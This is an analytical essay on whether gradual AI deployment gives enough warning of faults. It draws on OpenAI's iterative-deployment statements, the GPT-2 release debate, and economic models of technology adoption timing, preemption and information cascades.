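# When competitors adopt together: herding in technology adoption and the safety case for gradual AI deployment

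## What gradual deployment promises, and what must hold for it to work

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of AI systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learning from how each one is used before releasing the next. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treats it as a principle of its safety work. The idea is that problems show up while a system is still fairly weak or has few users, so the developer can fix them before they do widespread harm.

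This takes time, because somebody has to notice a fault, report it and get it fixed before most of the eventual users have the system. Economists have long studied how technologies spread among competing firms, which sometimes adopt together rather than one by one. If most banks take up the same AI system within a few months because none of them wants to fall behind, a fault that takes half a year to appear will appear in all of them at once. But firms also wait to see how a new technology works for others. Whether joint adoption leaves too little time to find problems depends on which tendency is stronger and on how long the faults take to appear.

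### OpenAI's case for learning by release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, explains the company's reasoning. OpenAI used to think of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or beats people at all cognitive tasks, as arriving in a single jump. It now expects the first AGI to be one point along a series of steadily more useful systems. If a jump is coming, developers can only practice for it by treating today's systems more cautiously than their risks warrant. If progress is continuous, developers can learn most about the next system from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

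OpenAI expects releases to teach it how people misuse its systems and which safeguards fail. It also expects gradual releases to give society time to adjust, since people meet slightly better systems each year instead of one transformed system all at once. OpenAI does not think it can predict every problem of alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions) through theory or find them all in the laboratory, so it tests its systems both before and after release.

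The post makes some substantial concessions. Lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, especially when the training method changes. OpenAI also foresees models whose risks outweigh their benefits. It might keep those in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools that the AI develops, not the AI itself. That is a retreat from wide release to staged access, where one system goes first to a few users and then to more. By November 2026 the company had built a similar order into its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sealed test environments during research, then closely monitored use inside the company, then release outside it.

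### GPT-2 and the quarrel over caution

OpenAI's best-known experiment with staged access came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write poems and a few coherent paragraphs before it drifted into nonsense. OpenAI cited the danger of misuse and withheld the full model and its source code, but let a handful of news outlets try a demonstration. It then released a partial version and, some months later, the full one. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that many academic researchers reacted badly because they thought the company was exaggerating the risk, and that some suspected a publicity stunt.

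Six years later, OpenAI seemed to agree with its critics. The 2025 post gives GPT-2 as the example of "outsized caution", which made sense to people who expected a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had been OpenAI's head of policy research and had worked on the release, objected. Nolan reports that he called the GPT-2 launch "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, saying that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learnt at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it. He said none of this had rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

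Neither side points to any wide harm from GPT-2, which is consistent with both accounts. Brundage's more serious complaint is about the burden of proof. He read the post as treating worries as alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and as implying that developers should otherwise, in his words, "just keep shipping". This is a serious objection to a policy of learning by release, because much of the evidence about a system comes from people using it. A developer who waits for proof of danger before holding back may get that proof only after the system has spread. How much this matters depends on how fast the system spreads.

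### Two meanings of "gradual"

OpenAI and Brundage both defended gradual release but meant different things by it. In 2025, OpenAI used "gradual" to mean small steps in capability from one system to the next. The GPT-2 release was gradual because a single system went slowly from a few users to many.

A developer can release models in small steps without spreading them slowly, or spread them slowly without keeping the steps small. A company could give a much more capable model to only fifty hospital researchers, which is a large step with a slow spread. It could also send a minor upgrade to all its users overnight. OpenAI can do this. *Pacing our model development*, an OpenAI newsletter from August 2026, puts its users at more than a billion. They have already been through the slow process of deciding to adopt the product, so OpenAI can change the model behind it without waiting for them to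 decide again.

Organisations face stronger limits on how fast they can adopt AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, an essay by the writers who describe AI as a "normal technology", lists several "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic effects: someone has to build products on it, firms have to change how they work, and regulation takes time. These limits are probably the best general reason to expect AI to spread slowly. But the same writers use them to argue about jobs and make a separate argument about misuse, since a fraudster doesn't have to reorganise a workflow or satisfy a compliance department. Wojciech Zaremba is more concerned about the timetable. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, Zaremba writes that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades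 to become resilient to electricity, and that the same process is taking years with AI.

When rivals rush to adopt an AI system together, it no longer spreads slowly. The rush doesn't change the size of the steps between systems. It hinders learning from one system to the next only if the next one arrives before anyone knows what was wrong with the last.

That could happen, because developers compete too. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who says that a frontier model earns good margins only until rivals catch up, and that "every week of delay" shortens that period. Ball adds that nobody builds hundred-billion-dollar data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. Developers therefore have a financial incentive to avoid both long gaps between releases and small first audiences.

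Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could keep to this, because some of its systems may differ greatly from anything already in use. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi thought OpenAI's document was strong given its assumptions, but disputed the assumption that AI will progress without abrupt phase changes.

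Even if capability grows at a steady pace, Trager's advice involves a trade-off between small steps and long gaps between releases. The size of each step is the pace of progress multiplied by the time since the last release, so a developer who releases monthly takes steps one-twelfth the size of those taken by a developer who releases yearly. Frequent small releases make a fault easier to trace, because little changed between the last good version and the first bad one. Long gaps give the fault time to appear before the next release. If a fault takes six months to show, the monthly developer will have released about six newer systems by then, while the yearly developer will have released none. A developer who wants both small steps and long gaps has to make progress more slowly.

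### Ten cafés and a delivery app

A food-delivery app opens in a town with a street of ten cafés. One café joins in January, a second in March, six more between May and August, and a ninth in November. The tenth never joins. A diffusion curve shows the share of cafés on the app over time. Here it starts almost flat, climbs steeply through the summer and flattens again. This S shape is common. The adoption hazard is the chance that a café not yet on the app joins in the next month. On this street, it is low in February and high in June.

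The app wrongly charges cafés commission on orders that customers have cancelled, and the overcharge appears only on the quarterly statement. The January café gets its first statement in April, and the owner complains to her neighbours. Eight of the ten cafés can still wait to adopt the app until the company fixes the fault. The warning time is the period between the first detectable sign of a problem and near-universal adoption. Here it runs from April to November.

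Suppose instead that nine cafés join in the same fortnight in January. This is clustering, which means that several rivals adopt at or near the same time, for whatever reason. All nine get a wrong statement in April, so none gets advance warning from another's experience.

One possible reason is that the app company halved its commission that week. Each owner made the same calculation and would have joined even with no other café on the street. Competitive herding produces the same clustering through a different cause. The commission doesn't change, but one café joins, its neighbours see their lunchtime customers ordering from it, and within days they join in response. Someone who saw only the diffusion curve could not tell the two cases apart.

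In April, both streets have the same problem. They differ if word of the fault gets out early, say from a café in the next town. An owner attracted by the low commission can weigh it against the overcharge and stay off the app. An owner who is losing her lunch trade may join anyway, because the overcharge costs her less than the lost customers do. Under competitive herding, even an early warning can have little effect on adoption.

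Some owners will do the opposite and deliberately wait to see a neighbour's statement before they sign anything. Economists call this informational free-riding. It spreads adoption over a longer period and lengthens the warning time, which makes it the main natural support for gradual deployment, though it depends on somebody adopting first.

### Five conditions

For early use to protect later users, five things have to hold:

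1. Users adopt at different times, so that some are still waiting when others run into trouble.
2. Early use brings the fault out.
3. Somebody recognises the fault and reports it.
4. Later adopters or regulators act on the report in time.
5. Those who have already adopted can go back.

Herding first undermines staggered adoption, as the nine cafés show. Its effect on the discovery of faults is mixed, because joint adoption can reveal some faults sooner. Suppose a different fault spoils one order in ten thousand and is obvious as soon as it happens. A café with fifty app orders a day would take about two hundred days to encounter it, while nine such cafés together would take about three weeks. Either way, there would be one spoiled order on the street. Joint adoption does little damage when faults are rare, obvious and quick to fix, and is harmful mainly when they stay hidden for a while,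 like the overcharge.

Early use can also fail to reveal a fault. Scale-dependent harm appears only once many actors use the same technology, so a quiet period with few users is little evidence that wider use will be safe. In *Locked Down*, Leicht observes that the beginnings of dangerous AI have so far come to light inside the leading laboratories, and that broad diffusion has not yet produced comparable risks. He does not treat this as support for wide release, because he expects less careful developers and people acting in bad faith to reach the same capabilities before long. His observation does favour staged access, since a problem that surfaces inside a laboratory exposes fewer people to harm.

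Discovering problems through deployment can also cause harm. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years, during which he helped draft its framework for managing severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for twelve major launches. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote in *The Atlantic*, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He accepts that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). But he argues that trial and error must sometimes end in error, and that each error becomes more dangerous as the systems become more capable, according to a Chinese-language summary in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI安全部门员工辞职，呼吁采取核电级别的防护措施*. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power stations, with layers of backup and slow,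 careful planning. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Reuters responded that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Robinson's objection would stand even if no two firms adopted at the same time. If the first failure is bad enough, even one early user can be too many. Staggered adoption limits how many people a fault reaches but doesn't reduce the harm to the first of them.

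Whether a fault is reported depends mostly on who learns of it and what they gain by reporting it. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a framework for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, with six initial reports. This covers what a developer sees and chooses to publish. But a bank that finds its AI system making costly mistakes may be content to let competitors that use the same system discover the problem themselves. Rivalry can therefore weaken reporting even where adoption is spread out.

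Somebody must have the power to act on a report, and in September 2026 OpenAI was still asking for part of that power to be created. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, which would bind OpenAI itself, and promised to support state laws until Congress passes them. According to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, policymakers who fail to invest early in resilience, meaning defences spread across society, may be forced into harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to keep most people from having advanced AI at all. Herding shortens the time regulators have to act. It also weakens adopters' resolve, as it did for the café owner, who knew about the overcharge and joined anyway.

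A developer can reverse course most easily before release. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for its coming models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that training was still on hold. It said it was not pausing its customer-facing products. After release, reversibility depends largely on where the system runs. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for everybody at once, so even heavily clustered adoption is partly reversible. If the developer has let people download the model, it cannot recall the copies.

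The reorganisation that makes a firm slow to adopt AI also makes it slow to give AI up, because by then the old way of working has gone, and perhaps some of the staff too. Herding makes giving it up harder still. A café that quits the app while its neighbours keep it loses its lunch trade to them. If all nine quit together, none would lose customers to another, but no owner can arrange that alone.

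## Models of rivals choosing when to adopt

Economists study the choice of when to adopt a technology as a timing game, in which each firm picks a date and its profit depends on the dates its rivals pick. For example, ten cafés might join an app one by one or all within the same two weeks, depending on what each owner gains by joining early and saves by waiting.

Most timing games assume that the cost of adopting falls over time, quickly at first and then more slowly, as suppliers improve the product. They also assume that the profit from adopting falls as more rivals adopt, because the technology no longer sets any of them apart. A firm that waits pays less but gives up the profit it would have earned in the meantime. If it had no rivals, it would adopt at what economists call the stand-alone date, when waiting another month would lose as much profit as it saved on the price.

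Firms can wait many years to adopt a new technology. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of these models, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking. The furnace dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12.2% of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80% in 1980.

### From fixed dates to races

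Jennifer Reinganum showed that a technology can spread this slowly even among identical firms, with no differences in wealth or willingness to gamble. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, analysed an industry of two firms that both use the best existing technology when a cheaper method comes along. Each chooses its adoption date at the start and keeps to it. The earlier adopter takes profit from its rival for a while, but the later one pays less for the technology. The firms end up on different dates because once one has chosen to adopt early, the other does better to wait for a lower price. Reinganum (1981), in *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology*, found the same pattern among many identical firms that all know exactly what the technology is worth. They adopt in sequence even in the limiting case of infinitely many firms.

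Reinganum attributed staggered adoption purely to strategic behaviour. Quirmbach (1986), in *The Diffusion of New Technology and the Market for an Innovation*, traced it to the fact that later adopters gain less and pay less, and thought strategic behaviour unnecessary. His explanation is more encouraging for gradual deployment, because staggered adoption then doesn't depend on any particular kind of rivalry.

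The weak point in Reinganum's model is its assumption that firms commit to their adoption dates. A firm that planned to adopt in 2030 would surely reconsider if it saw its rival installing the technology in 2027. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms watch each other and respond at once. Suppose one of two firms plans to adopt first, on the date that suits it best, and expects to earn more than its rival by doing so. The rival could take that profit by adopting a day earlier. The first firm would then want to adopt a day before that, and so on. The undercutting stops only when adoption is so early, and so expensive, that leading is worth no more than following. Adopting earlier than would otherwise be profitable, to keep a rival from adopting first, is called preemption.

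The two firms still adopt at different times. The gap between them is longer than it was under commitment, because the leader adopts earlier and the follower's date is unchanged. With only two firms, fear of a rival gives the follower more time to watch what happens, but it also makes the leader start using the technology when people know less about it.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may hold off and then adopt together at a late date. Suppose two firms each earn 5 a year with their old technology. If both adopt the new one, they earn 6 each. If only one does, it earns 6.3 and the other drops to 4.8. Adopting costs 20 now and about a tenth less each year, and the firms discount future money at 10% a year. A firm left behind would follow in year 12.0, so the leader would earn 6.3 only until then. If both wait until year 13.9,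 each gains 1.25 in today's money compared with never adopting. A firm that adopts alone before then can gain at most 1.21, so both wait.

If the lone adopter's profit rises from 6.3 to 7, adopting before the rival becomes worth 2.0, and the firms no longer wait to adopt together. One firm adopts at about year 2 and the other at year 12.

Even with the smaller prize, the firms can end up racing to adopt if each expects the other to go first. One then adopts at year 8 and the other at year 12, and both end up with 0.9, less than if both had waited. According to Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole gave several arguments for regarding the late joint date as the reasonable outcome. The firms can reach this outcome without signing an agreement. But waiting to adopt together postpones faults without giving any warning of them, since both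 firms start on the same day with no experience of use.

Hendricks doubted that firms race as hard as the preemption model implies. He assumed that each firm sees a small chance that its rival is an imitator, which can copy an adopter but lacks the staff and equipment to go first. If the rival passes up an opportunity to adopt, the firm starts to think it is facing an imitator and feels less pressure to adopt first. This gives even an innovator a reason to hold back and pass for an imitator. The firms wait for a time and then adopt at unpredictable moments, and both keep some of the gain from waiting. Hendricks points to an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey on a game that is close to a step-by-step version of this one. Standard theory predicts that the first player will end the game at the first move, but that happened in 37 of 662 games.

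### The race for second place

*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that firms racing to adopt a technology can end up adopting together if there are at least three of them, but never if there are only two. The paper explains this by working backwards from the last firm to adopt.

The third firm to adopt has no rivals left to preempt, so it waits for its stand-alone date. Before then, the two remaining firms compete to adopt second, because the second adopter shares the market with only one rival until the third firm adopts. Each tries to adopt before the other, which moves the second adoption earlier, to the date when adopting second is worth no more than adopting third.

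A firm considering going first knows when the race for second place will end, and that its time alone in the market will end then too. If that date is early, going first means paying a higher price for a short period of extra profit. If the extra profit is also small, no firm wants to go first, so none adopts until that date, when two adopt at once.

The exact condition for the first two adoptions to coincide is that the second adoption date falls on or before the stand-alone date, when a firm would adopt if it could keep the lone adopter's profit forever. Before that date, even a firm with a permanent profit would rather wait, so no firm will adopt early for a profit that lasts only until its rival adopts.

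Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model rules out firms adopting together by accident. If several firms try to adopt at the same instant, only one succeeds, and the others can then decide at that same instant whether to go ahead. Two firms therefore adopt together only if each still wants to after seeing the other do it. The firms all know what the technology is worth, so they don't copy one another by inferring its value from rivals' choices, which is the usual explanation of herds. There is no network effect either, since each adoption makes the technology less profitable for everyone else. The result is still competitive herding because the firms react to one another, in this case to a race that each foresees.

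### Three firms in numbers

These figures are again invented for illustration. As in the two-firm case, the discount rate is 10% and adopting in year t costs 20·exp(−0.2t) in today's money. Three identical firms earn nothing from the technology until they adopt. An adopter earns 2 a year when it is the only firm with the technology, 1.1 when two firms have it, and 1 when all three do.

By waiting a little longer, the last firm loses profit at a rate of exp(−0.1t) a year and saves cost at a rate of 4·exp(−0.2t), both in today's money. The two rates are equal when exp(0.1t) = 4, in year 13.9.

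The present value of one unit of money received in year t is x = exp(−0.1t), so x = 0.25 in year 13.9. Adopting second in year t instead of third brings extra profit of 11(x − 0.25) and costs an extra 20(x² − 0.0625). Firms competing to be second choose earlier and earlier dates until the two amounts are equal, at x = 0.3, which is year 12.0.

The date of the first adoption is calculated the same way. The lone adopter's profit of 2 lasts until year 12.0, so the race stops when 20(x − 0.3) = 20(x² − 0.09), which gives x = 0.7, or year 3.6. The first firm pays 14 in that year for technology that costs 6 in year 12.0 and 5 in year 13.9. Each of the three firms gains 1.25 in today's money.

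If the lone adopter earns only 1.15 a year instead, the race for second place still ends in year 12.0. But a firm that could earn 1.15 a year forever would not want to adopt before year 12.5. So no firm adopts before the race ends, and the first two adopt together in year 12.0, followed by the third in year 13.9. The first two firms switch from separate dates to a shared one when the lone adopter's profit falls to 1.2.

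Reinganum's firms, which commit to their dates in advance, would behave differently under the same assumptions:

| Lone adopter earns | Adoption years if firms commit to dates | Adoption years if firms watch each other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9, 12.9, 13.9 | 3.6, 12.0, 13.9 |
| 1.15 | 12.5, 12.9, 13.9 | 12.0, 12.0, 13.9 |

Firms spread out their adoption when the prize for being first is large and adopt close together when it is small. Suppose the technology has a fault that takes two years to show. With the large prize, the first adopter discovers the fault in year 5.6. The other two firms then have more than six years to demand a repair or stay away, and the last has more than eight. With the small prize, the first two firms discover the fault in year 14.0, just after the third has adopted, so the third gets no warning.

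The race explains only part of this. With the small prize, firms that commit to dates also adopt within a year and a half of one another, and the two-year fault affects them too. They adopt close together because they face the same falling cost and would earn nearly the same profit in any position in the order. When firms can watch each other, the gap of about five months between the first two adopters also disappears.

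Even a prize large enough to keep firms far apart when the cost falls slowly may keep them only a year apart when it falls quickly. If the cost fell by about 60% a year instead of a tenth, the three adoptions would come at about years 2.1, 3.1 and 3.3, even with the large prize. The two-year fault would then appear in year 4.1, after all three firms had adopted.

### How much weight the result can bear

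The prize for being first can look quite large and still be too small to keep firms from adopting together. In one example, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler give a lone adopter a profit of 440 and each of three adopters 150. If two adopters earn 300 each, the first two firms adopt together, although a lone adopter would earn almost half as much again. If two adopters earn 240 each, the firms adopt separately. At 300, second place is so much better than third that firms start racing for it early, which leaves the first adopter too little time alone to make going first worthwhile.

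Small changes in profit can also change the size of a bunch. In a five-firm example, a lone adopter earns 340, two adopters earn 320 each, four earn 280 each and five earn 270 each. If three adopters earn 300 each, all five firms adopt on separate dates. If three earn 308 each, the second and third firms adopt together, and if three earn 316 each, the first three do. In the basic model, the last firm always adopts later than the others because it has no rivals left to race. If the market has room for only some of the firms, they also race for the last profitable place, and a bunch can form at the end.

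The result depends heavily on the firms being alike. *Sunk costs, entry and clustering* (Matros, Smirnov and Wait, 2023) studies three firms with different costs of entering a market and finds that entries never coincide if the two most efficient firms' costs differ at all. Real firms always differ a little, so exact bunching is probably rare. But a safety argument doesn't need exact bunching, because two adoptions a week apart give no more useful warning than two on the same day. The finding rules out identical dates but doesn't establish how far apart the dates are.

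Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model also assumes that a firm that has not adopted earns the same amount however many rivals have. This fits a new market, where no firm has customers yet, but not the café owner who loses her lunch trade to neighbours on the app. The assumption rules out the late truce that Fudenberg and Tirole found. It also ensures equal payoffs for any number of firms, whereas they had shown that payoffs need not be equal with more than two. Fudenberg and Tirole's model, in which both a race and a truce are possible, is therefore a closer fit for a bank that fears losing existing customers to a rival's AI service.

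Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler showed that preemption alone can lead rivals to adopt at the same time, or make one firm's adoption speed up the others'. Several statistical studies have found such patterns, but the patterns alone don't show that firms are learning from each other or gain from using the same technology.

### When each adopter makes the technology more useful

Many technologies become more valuable as others adopt them, so one firm's adoption makes adoption more attractive to its rivals. This effect, called strategic complementarity, counteracts the advantage of adopting first.

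*Networks, Options and Preemption* (Mason and Weeds, 2000) puts the two forces in one model and adds uncertain demand. Its example is two entrepreneurs who may each open a shop on the same street. A second shop brings more shoppers to the street, which helps both. But the first to open can take the best site, in the middle, and compete harder with whoever comes later. If the first does this, the rival opens much later, once demand has grown. If the first takes one end of the street instead, the rival takes the other and they open at the same time. Firms that adopt together do so later than the leader in a race, but earlier than the follower.

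One example is from the early web. Each firm that set up a website helped the others by getting customers used to buying online. But an early firm could get a valuable address cheaply, and in 1997 business.com sold for $150,000.

Mason and Weeds then compared what rivals do with what they would do if they cooperated to maximise their combined value. Rivals adopt together too rarely. They sometimes race when both would gain by waiting for each other, but they never make the opposite mistake. A leader that races also adopts too early. Uncertainty usually makes firms wait, but it can bring the first adoption forward when network effects are large.

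The benchmark here is the firms' own profit, which leaves out harm to customers or bystanders and the value of an early warning. By that standard, firms on a network bunch too little. Somebody worried about a hidden fault might welcome the staggered adoption, because the other firms can learn from the impatient leader. An industry body that helped its members move to a new AI system together could raise their profits and remove that chance to learn.

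### Deploying before the risks are understood

In all these models, a firm that adopts too early wastes its own money. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) instead treat waiting as a way to reduce the risk of a disaster. Two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, such as a military use of AI, and each can deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better. A state with more knowledge can get the same performance at less risk. In their model, a disaster caused by either state harms both, and each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

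Stafford and his colleagues found that whether a close race between two rivals is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on how hostile they are and how far behind the weaker one is. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, so a wide gap is safer than a close race. If hostility is high and the laggard is close enough to have a real chance of winning, it cuts corners on safety and takes the risk. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk, because the laggard can compete with a version of the technology that it understands better.

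They also found that safety research can backfire. If neither side is using the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version somewhat safer may tempt them to use it. This is called risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they have better brakes. It can cancel part of the benefit or leave the overall risk higher than before. If competitors are already using the most dangerous version, making it safer reduces the risk, because they can't switch to a more dangerous one.

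The model is about states, and its results apply only partly to companies. Few companies regard a competitor's success as a catastrophe, so most commercial rivalry is closer to the moderate case. But a company about to run out of money while its rivals pull ahead closely resembles the desperate laggard.

A later model, from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), bears more directly on the prize for being first. In this model, states again trade safety against performance, and races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning by more.

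This complicates the lesson from the three firms. There, a large prize gave the later adopters years in which to learn, but it also brought the first adoption forward from year 12.0 to year 3.6. If the first adopter's mistakes harm mainly itself, everyone else benefits from this trade-off. If they can harm everyone, the long gap comes too late to help, and a small prize with a late, bunched start may be safer. Much then depends on whether anyone uses the extra years before adoption to find faults in other ways, such as testing, because waiting for the price to fall doesn't by itself reveal anything about safety.

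### Hidden faults, upgrades and trials

In the commercial timing games described so far, the technology has no hidden faults. Firms know what they will earn in each position, or at worst are unsure how demand will grow. Even a little doubt about the technology itself can change their behaviour. In Hoppe's model, a technology may turn out not to raise profits, and the first adoption reveals whether it does. If success is likely enough, two firms race to adopt first. Below a certain probability, each prefers the other to go first, which is called informational free-riding. Racing is so wasteful that a slightly lower chance of success can leave both firms better off.

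That gives gradual deployment some support, since early warning is most valuable for doubtful technologies. But the doubt in Hoppe's model is about profit, and the first adoption settles it immediately. The risk of a fault that injures customers and takes two years to appear would deter firms less, particularly if they expected somebody else to pay for it.

*Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models delayed results in research rather than adoption. Investors compete to be first to an innovation that may be impossible, and each attempt takes a fixed time to succeed or fail. When this delay is long, investment comes in waves with breaks between them, because investors fear that someone who started earlier is about to win. If the delay is long enough and investors can choose when to invest as well as how much, they invest in batches spaced one delay apart, so each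 batch can see how the previous one turned out. Adopters who behaved this way would be bunched, but later batches would have some warning from earlier ones. They have less reason to do so, though, because one firm's success with an AI system doesn't prevent others from succeeding.

Most of the models also let each firm adopt only once, with no way to reverse it, whereas AI systems change every few months. In *Better Late than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) let a product improve for as long as a firm keeps developing it. They found cases in which one firm enters early with a poor version and the other earns more by entering later with a good one, which would be a strong reason for patience. But Hoppe reports that she and Lehmann-Grube later analysed a model of this kind and found that the later entrant earns more only when development is expensive enough, and that the firms always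 race to be first if quality improves at no cost.

Riordan and Salant (1994) let firms adopt more than once. When two firms compete on price, one makes every upgrade and the other makes none, although this need not happen under other forms of competition. Neither model fits a firm that subscribes to an AI system on the developer's servers, because the developer can upgrade the system without the firm deciding anything. If ten such firms subscribe on different dates, the staggered dates protect them only from faults in versions that early subscribers have already used.

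Finally, adoption in these models is all or nothing. Hoppe noted in 2002 that economists had paid little attention to how a technology starts to spread inside a firm. A hospital might try an AI system in one clinic for a year before extending it to the rest, and would count as an adopter from the first day. If nine hospitals began such trials in the same month, their adoption dates would coincide, but a fault that appeared within the year would not affect most of their patients. Firms can also sign up at different times and then all move from trial to full use at once, perhaps because one of them has done so.

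## Models of firms copying one another under uncertainty

In most timing games, firms know what a technology will earn them and compete over when to adopt it. But a firm considering a new AI system is often unsure whether it will be profitable, and other firms' decisions are an easy source of evidence. Two papers from 1992 showed that firms learning from one another in this way can all be wrong, even if every one of them reasons correctly. Nine of ten banks could buy an unprofitable system, and the tenth could take their purchases as strong evidence that it is profitable.

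Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 diners who arrive one at a time at two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is the better one. Each also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner infers the first diner's tip. It cancels her own, so she falls back on the initial odds and chooses A too. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

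### Firms whose tests are right 70% of the time

In an information cascade, each firm does best to copy earlier firms whatever its own information suggests. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often cascades happen. Suppose firms decide in a fixed order whether to adopt a technology that is equally likely to succeed or fail. A firm gains as much from success as it loses from failure, so it adopts whenever it thinks success is more likely. Each firm runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It sees earlier firms' decisions but not their test results.

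The first firm follows its test. If it adopts, the second firm knows that the first test was favourable. If the second firm's test is favourable too, it adopts. If not, the two tests cancel out and the second firm tosses a coin.

Suppose the second firm adopts. The third doesn't know whether it did so because of a favourable test or a coin toss, but the two adoptions together put the chance of success at 75%. An unfavourable test of its own would lower this to 57%, which is still more than half, so the third firm adopts whatever its test shows. The fourth learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position as the third.

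Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two firms make different choices, their evidence cancels out and the third firm starts afresh. This happens only if the two tests disagree and the coin toss then goes against copying, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. The probability that a cascade has begun is therefore 79% after two firms and 96% after four.

These cascades end on the wrong choice 24.7% of the time. A firm that relied only on its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps each firm a little. But if 25 firms shared their test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

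The exact figure depends on how firms break ties. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a *Journal of Economic Literature* survey of thirty years of this research, assumes that a firm with evenly balanced evidence follows its own test. The second firm's decision then reveals its test result, and the share of wrong cascades falls to 15.5%.

Under either rule, later adopters' decisions add no evidence. In the coin-toss version, the chance that the technology pays off is 75% after two adoptions in a row and still 75% after two thousand. A regulator would therefore be wrong to infer from a high adoption rate that hundreds of firms had each examined and approved the technology. Later adopters do add experience of using the technology, which these basic models leave out.

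A cascade can even rest on a single firm's test. If the first firm's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, every later firm copies the first regardless of its own result. The industry is then wrong 29% of the time, more often than if every firm's test were right 70% of the time. A published benchmark can have the same effect if it is slightly more reliable than any firm's own test.

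One remedy for herding is to keep early decisions independent. According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not just follow senior ones. Banerjee found that a group may do better if its first few members cannot see one another's choices. An AI developer using staged access could give several customers separate trials and collect each customer's verdict before telling it what the others decided.

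### When copying stops short of a cascade

In the 70% example, firms can only adopt or refuse, which hides how confident they are. If a firm can choose how much of a technology to adopt, and adopts more when it is more confident, others can infer its evidence from how much it adopts. A hospital that starts with one clinic reveals more to its neighbours than a hospital that just signs a contract. The survey finds that cascades can still form if firms with different levels of confidence make the same choice, for instance because they all buy the full package.

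A wrong cascade also cannot last forever if some firms may have extremely strong evidence, because a firm with strong enough evidence will eventually go against the herd. But the wait can be very long, and according to the survey, data cannot show whether such evidence is very rare or nonexistent. Overconfidence can also help, because a manager who overrates her own judgement acts on it and so reveals what she knows to others.

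Most of this theory leaves out the rivalry described in the previous section. In the basic models, each firm's profit depends only on whether the technology works, however many others adopt it. The survey excludes models in which adopters affect one another's profits. According to the survey, if each adopter reduces the others' profits, firms may stop acting alike even though cascades still occur. Herding through copying is therefore more plausible for software that cuts every buyer's costs than for a product that only the first few sellers can profit from.

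### Few early adopters, then a surge or a collapse

Firms can usually choose when to decide, and they have a reason to wait if they can learn from other firms' decisions. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, model firms that can each invest now or wait to see how many others invest. If all the others were about to invest, a firm would learn a lot by waiting, so it would wait. If none were, it would learn nothing by waiting and might as well invest now. The firms therefore cannot all plan to invest now or all plan to wait, so each invests now with a probability that leaves firms indifferent between investing and waiting.

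In an invented example with very many firms, a technology is equally likely to succeed or fail. If it will succeed, 70% of firms find a use for it; if it will fail, only 30% do. A firm that has found a use therefore puts the chance of success at 70%. Investing earns 40 if the technology succeeds and loses 60 if it fails, so the firm expects to gain 10. Waiting one period reduces the value of any gain by 5%.

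In the first period, the average number of firms that invest is 0.85 if the technology pays and 0.36 if it fails. These averages are practically the same for a thousand firms as for a million. Chamley and Gale found that, in general, additional firms beyond a certain point only add to the number that wait.

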